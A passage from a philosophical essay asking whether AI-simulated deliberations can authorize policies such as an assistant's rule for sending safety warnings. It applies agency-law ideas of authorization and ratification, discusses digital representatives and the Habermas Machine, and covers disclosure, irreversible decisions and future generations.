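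If a model has a good record, anyone who departs from a modeled discussion could also be expected to explain why. Governments sometimes treat scientific advice this way, letting a minister overrule the advisers but requiring reasons. If a model had repeatedly predicted complaints that users later made, a developer that ignored its latest prediction would owe its users an explanation. Requiring an explanation demands less proof of the model's reliability than giving it authority, because a mistaken requirement takes someone an afternoon of writing and leaves the decision open. The requirement should fall on the developer, which has the power to make the rule, and not on users. If Mina had to rebut 500 modeled participants before anyone listened to her, the model would have a kind of authority over her.

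Authority is most plausible in narrow matters where people can check the answers. Suppose the assistant has to decide which crisis line to show a frightened user late at night and, according to records, people who call the number it picks get through more often than people who search for one themselves. A user has good reason to call that number without weighing the alternatives, and hardly anyone cares about making the choice themselves, so both of Raz's conditions seem to hold. But the developer probably doesn't need a modeled agreement for this, because a table of waiting times would work as well as a discussion of them among 500 participants.

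Anne Jeffrey defends *limited epistocracy*, a larger role for expert institutions. These institutions would have power only in non-political fields that become politically relevant, and would issue directives that leave citizens several workable options. Something similar might suit part of the warning rule. If the developer had a well-tested way to tell which kinds of warning reach people in time, it could rule out those that don't and let each user choose among the rest, such as a call from a trained counsellor or a message to a friend the user has named in advance.

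A record of predicting delays does not show how to weigh other people's safety against Mina's privacy, so it still leaves open whether the assistant should break confidences at all. On that question, even a very reliable model would give the developer a reason to listen carefully and explain itself, but it would not give the developer authority over Mina.

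## How real people could authorize or ratify a modeled agreement

The owner's brother had no power to lend her bicycle, however well he knew her. She can give him that power by telling him beforehand that he may lend it, which is *authorization*. If he has already lent it in her name without asking, she can accept the loan afterwards, which is *ratification*, and the borrower is then not at fault. Mina could do either with a modeled agreement.

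The law of agency, which covers people who act for others, has detailed rules for authorization and ratification. These rules apply to models only by analogy. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on the subject, writes that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, so in law the developer would be acting, not its software. The analogy is still useful because courts have long had to decide when one person's act counts as another's.

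### A model that speaks for one person

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tried to build models that could stand in for particular people. They used data from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, read an AI-written draft of what the group had in common, and wrote a critique of the draft. The researchers trained language models, or *digital representatives*, to take over only the critique, using the person's opinion and sometimes other information about them.

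A good representative does not have to use the words the person would have used. Suppose Mina's own critique would lead to a final statement that she rates 6 out of 7, and her representative's critique leads to a differently worded statement that she also rates 6. On the paper's definition, it has represented her well. Roughly, representatives are good if, for each participant i,

E[gᵢ(outcome with the real people)] ≈ E[gᵢ(outcome with the representatives)]

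where gᵢ measures how much participant i likes an outcome and E is the average over many runs. The full definition takes the worst case over a range of decision procedures.

When the researchers replaced every critique in a group with one from a trained model, the participants' estimated agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all. Untrained models did significantly worse. But another model made these estimates, and no participant judged her own representative. Jarrett and colleagues say that human endorsement would be the strongest test.

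One participant accepted some kind of wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The larger trained model wrote much the same. The smaller one wrote that it agreed with the draft, which "captures the nuances of the issue well", so the participant's only objection would have disappeared.

A test based on outcomes could miss such a loss. According to an AI judge, replacing one person's critique changed the final statement fairly little, even when an untrained model wrote the replacement. The researchers think this is because the system that writes the statements tends to disregard unusual critiques. A representative could therefore leave out Mina's objection and still score well if the system would have ignored it anyway. Before relying on a representative, she should want to read what it says for her as well as the final statement.

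Jarrett and colleagues propose their representatives for simulations that help improve decision procedures, not as substitutes for human accountability. Nobody in the study authorized a model to decide anything.

### What a permission has to cover

Suppose the developer offers Mina a digital representative and she accepts. How much has she authorized? The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), part of an influential summary of American law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person shows that she agrees to let another act on her behalf and under her control, and the other agrees to do so. Mina's old survey answers don't meet this definition, because she told the researchers what she thought without agreeing to let anyone act for her.

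She also has to know what she is permitting. People can give broad permission, such as letting a relative handle everything to do with a house sale. The rules are stricter when the agent has a conflict of interest, such as when it also acts for the other side. It must then act in good faith, disclose the facts that would affect her judgment, and deal fairly with her. Her consent must cover a specific act, or a type of act that she could reasonably expect.

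The developer has a conflict of this kind because it wants a rule that is cheap to apply and also runs the model that represents Mina on that rule. Ticking a box under the terms of service would not be enough to authorize the model. Mina would need to know which records it uses, how often it has been wrong about people like her, and who writes its instructions. She would also need to know whether the same system represents people whose interests conflict with hers, which it does if it writes all 500 parts.

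Mina can also limit her permission. She might let the representative decide how warnings are worded but not whether the assistant sends any, or have the permission expire after a year. Some acts cannot be delegated. A student can't send a friend to sit her exam, because the exam is meant to test what she knows. Accepting a moral norm may be similar, if Habermas is right that nobody can say yes or no for another person. Mina's permission could then still oblige her to go along with the result, as a contract would, but it would not mean that the others had convinced her.

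According to the American Law Institute, an agent's authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should realize the person would no longer agree. Suppose a newspaper reports that the assistant's warnings have sent police to forty wrong addresses. A human agent would call Mina before voting for more warnings. A model that learned from her earlier writing might keep voting for them, so the developer would have to decide in advance what kinds of news would suspend the permission.

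Mina must also be able to withdraw her authorization. Otherwise she would lose the sovereignty that authorization was supposed to preserve. In American law, a person can normally revoke an agent's authority even if she has promised not to, with exceptions such as some arrangements for voting company shares. But revoking it on Tuesday does not normally undo what the agent did on Monday, so Mina needs to hear about a decision in time to step in. That is hard if her representative answers thousands of small questions a day, as Leike's proposal might require.

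A person can also sign a document that keeps a permission in force after they lose the ability to withdraw it. S, the patient who left no instructions, could have told her husband in writing to follow a preference predictor. He would then be carrying out a choice she had made, even though the software supplied the answer.

### Accepting the result afterwards

The developer might instead show Mina the finished rule and ask whether she accepts it. DeMott, a Duke University law professor who led the drafting of the American summary, explains in *Ratification* that a person who ratifies an act is bound as if she had authorized it from the start. She writes that ratification requires more specific consent than many authorizations do. The person must know all the material facts, and it must be clear what she is accepting.

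In one case she describes, a man's lawyer settled his injury claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The man got $25,000 from a fund that compensates the clients of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court refused to treat that as clear ratification, because nothing he had signed stated that taking the fund's money would ratify the settlement.

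Mina would need the text of the rule, an estimate of how often warnings are mistaken, and a plain statement that the 410 acceptances came from software. If she accepts because she believes 410 real people talked it over and agreed, she has relied on a false belief. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for American juries, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of the relevant events.

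Mina must also be free to refuse. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* describes shareholder ratification as full disclosure followed by "knowing and uncoerced assent". If refusing means losing an account that holds five years of her notes, her agreement is mainly evidence that she wants to keep them. The developer could let people who refuse take their data with them, or keep the old rule in force until the vote is over.

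The easiest method would be an email saying that anyone who does not reply within thirty days accepts the rule. DeMott writes that a person does not consent merely by staying silent after learning what an agent did, even if she knows all the facts. Exceptions include cases where the two sides have treated silence as agreement before, or where the person keeps a benefit of the deal. Harris adds in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court* that the law may hold someone to an act if she knew the facts and waited too long to object.

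These exceptions don't help the developer much. Mina may never have opened the email, and she may keep using the assistant only for recipes. According to DeMott, South African law treats conduct as ratification only when it has no other reasonable interpretation. That standard seems fair here because the company could easily have put two buttons in its email.

A deadline is still reasonable. DeMott compares the right to ratify to a financial option, because the person can wait to see how things turn out before she decides. Without a deadline, Mina could wait until the rule had protected or embarrassed her, while everyone else had to plan around it. But if she misses the deadline, the developer should record that she has not accepted.

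"Ratification" may also be a slightly stronger term than the developer needs. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes its definition as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", and a program is not another person. It may be simpler to say that the model drafted a proposal and Mina accepted it. However, ratification would cover warnings the assistant has already sent, while accepting a proposal would cover only later ones.

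Either way, Mina's own act binds her. If a single employee had drafted the same rule and Mina had accepted it with the same knowledge, she would have the same duty. A better model makes it more likely that she will be offered a rule she can accept.

### The Habermas Machine

One system combines modeled votes with real ones. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had people in small groups, usually of five, use what they called the Habermas Machine:

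1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and a simulated election picks the most promising.
3. The people rank the statements they receive, and the winner goes back to them for written criticism.
4. The machine writes new versions in the light of the criticism. The people rank these, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

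The modeled votes thus decide which drafts people see, and the real votes decide which draft wins.

The experiments had 5,734 participants, all in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but were not professionals. In three other groups of participants, 64% to 68% of final choices favoured the revised statement over the original.

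Participants also came to agree more. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side and the share on the other, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When participants only read and rated one another's opinions, agreement did not change.

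The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. In an analysis of the texts, minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which matched the minority's average share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones. Still, people's own views shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority. A test with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population gave similar results, though they didn't hear expert evidence, which members of a citizens' assembly normally do.

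These people accepted or rejected the statements themselves, which Mina's modeled participant could not do for her. But it is less clear what they accepted, because, as Tessler and colleagues note, someone may endorse a statement for fairly reporting a disagreement without agreeing with all of it. A supporter and an opponent of voting at 16 could both endorse a statement that their group was divided but wanted better civics lessons, without either of them ratifying a voting age. A developer that wanted users to ratify a rule would have to ask them whether they accept it as a rule.

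Critics doubt that the process is deliberation. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design overvalues agreement, confines people to a private exchange with the machine, and limits them to supplying opinions and rating texts. In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that the participants never talk to one another, and notes that the study did not measure whether they came to trust or respect people they disagreed with. He also worries that people may examine a text less critically if they think a machine is neutral.

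Tessler and colleagues concede that working separately has drawbacks, including that participants miss a chance to build relationships. They compare their method with reading other people's opinions, but this does not answer the critics because that condition had no live discussion either. Habermas's own argument for discussion also supports the critics. Participants receive one another's reasons mostly through the machine's paraphrase, so they can hardly hold each other to reasons they have heard each other accept. Their individual acceptance can still count as consent, but Sætra's worry about neutrality applies here too, since acceptance means less if people barely examined the text.

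### Simulations before a real discussion

A simulation can also be useful before any real person decides. In *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* (*Journal of Deliberative Democracy*, 2026), Rountree and Gastil propose using them for "deliberation-making" instead of decision-making. Facilitators could practise on a modeled group, try a different intervention when an argument goes badly, and compare the results.

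Rountree and Gastil's other main example is a health official who has 72 hours to consult the public in a new epidemic. The official has a model write a discussion of travel limits and quarantine, edits a five-page summary, and sends it to the affected communities for comment. It takes minutes to produce something concrete for people to criticize. But Rountree and Gastil reject fully replacing human deliberation, because decision-makers would then have to defer blindly to a program.

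They are less strict about advice. They suggest that a local government with little money might run a simulation in place of an advisory assembly. Officials would still make the decision, since such an assembly only advises, but residents would lose a discussion they might have had.

The developer could use a simulation to draft several versions of the warning rule and list the objections to each, then give the list to a few hundred real users. That might save the users a day, but it could also lead them to consider only the model's objections and overlook others, such as Mina's wish for a place where nobody is assessing her. The developer could guard against this by asking users for their own objections before showing them the model's.

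### When most people accept

Suppose the developer gives 10,000 users the facts, lets them discuss the rule and makes refusal easy. Of these, 8,200 accept and 1,800, including Mina, refuse. The 8,200 have accepted the rule only for themselves, since they had no permission to accept it for Mina.

The developer can't simply let the 1,800 opt out, because the man planning to hurt his former partner could then opt out too. Applying a single rule to everyone needs a further argument, perhaps the usual one for majority rule: the matter requires a common decision, every user had an equal vote and a real chance to persuade the others, and the rule violates nobody's basic rights. That argument may well succeed, but it relies on the real vote, not on the 410 earlier modeled acceptances.

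### Who authorizes the procedure

Users might also vote to let a modeled assembly settle minor questions for a year. Mina could then ask who decided that a majority vote was enough to set up the assembly. If the developer holds another vote on that, Mina can ask who chose the voters and the wording. Each authorization seems to need an earlier one.

Unanimous agreement at the start would end this regress. In John Locke's account, people who join a political society agree to accept majority decisions from then on. Twelve neighbours who share a garden could do the same, but a company with millions of users will never get all of them to agree.

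Zaghouani (2026) suggests a partial solution in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* for systems that help real people deliberate. Software would score draft statements by how many people would endorse them, how well they cover the views of the group and its minorities, and how many important criticisms they leave out. Before the discussion, facilitators and representatives of the participants would agree on limits for the weight of each score and sign them as a "deliberation constitution". This is better than letting an engineer set the weights, but somebody still has to choose the representatives.

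The regress probably has to end in something that does not itself need authorization. If people have a moral claim to an equal say, a fair vote has some standing before anyone has voted to adopt it. A legislature or regulator that already has authority could also set the procedure. Every parliament faces the same problem, but it can point to past elections, courts, and ways of changing its rules, which a company's new modeled assembly does not yet have.

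Another simulation cannot settle whether a modeled agreement has authority. If the developer models its users and finds that they would agree to decisions by modeled agreement, it has only produced another modeled agreement, and Mina can ask the same question about that one.

### Control over the design

Whoever designs the simulation chooses the profiles, the instructions and when to stop. In the Korean debates, one added line of instructions stopped participants from changing sides. The stopping rule can be as powerful. Suppose the developer prefers rule A, under which software sends warnings by itself, and A wins 31% of simulated discussions. If the developer runs the simulation up to ten times and publishes the first run that A wins, the chance that it will have such a run to publish is

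1 − 0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.98

Nobody reading the published transcript could detect this. Rountree and Gastil therefore want organizers to disclose the software, the prompts, what they can about the training data, and how many times they ran the simulation. The developer could go further by announcing the number of runs in advance and publishing every run.

Disclosure helps only if people can act on what they find. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, lists the concentration of deliberative infrastructure in private hands among the risks of combining AI with public deliberation. A developer that rules on complaints about its own prompts has little reason to uphold them.

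Zaghouani proposes giving each participant three challenges per round against clauses that misrepresent them, and giving more to people whose views are rare. The software could also regenerate a statement without one person's contribution to show what difference it made. These are plans for testing, and they assume that participants are present. In a purely modeled discussion, Mina would first have to learn that a modeled participant represented her. She could then read what it said and correct it, and someone independent of the developer should decide whether a correction requires a new run.

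### Decisions that cannot be undone

Ratification is worth much less when refusal can no longer change anything. An electricity company might model the residents of a valley, report that they would accept a dam, and build it. If the company asks the real residents only once the valley is under water, most may say yes because they now need the electricity and the compensation. DeMott notes that people sometimes ratify an unauthorized act only because they would lose more by refusing. The residents' yes may settle what happens next, but it hardly shows that they accept losing the valley.

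If a modeled agreement would lead to irreversible action, people have to authorize it beforehand, and their authorization should name the decision. A general permission to "represent my views on local planning" should not be enough to authorize flooding someone's house. There should also be a delay between the model's answer and the first irreversible step, so that people have time to revoke their permission.

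The developer can easily repeal the warning rule, but it can't undo a warning that has already been sent. If police go to Mina's door because of an angry joke, her neighbours will remember it even after the policy changes. The developer should therefore ask users before the assistant sends its first warning. If an emergency leaves no time to ask, it may have to act without asking, as the doctor did with the bleeding man.

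### People who do not exist yet

The two reactors at Shin-Kori will leave radioactive waste that people will have to deal with for thousands of years. People who are not yet born cannot authorize anyone now, and they cannot later ratify the decision in the legal sense. DeMott explains that in American law, a person can ratify an act only if she existed when the agent acted. Some legal systems similarly prevent a company from ratifying contracts that its founders made in its name before it existed.

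Future people can still reject a policy or accept it from their own time onwards, but they cannot make it true that anyone had their permission in 2017.

Future people can't be surveyed to build profiles of them, and what they want will depend partly on what people do now. People could still use a model to advocate for them, as Habermas allowed for absent people, and to raise questions such as what happens if a storage site leaks in 400 years, but the people who build the reactors would have to answer those questions.

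They could also leave more decisions to later generations. If engineers keep the waste retrievable, people in 2200 can move it or treat it by a better method. But somebody has to guard it until then, and nobody today can ask the future guards whether they would rather have it sealed.
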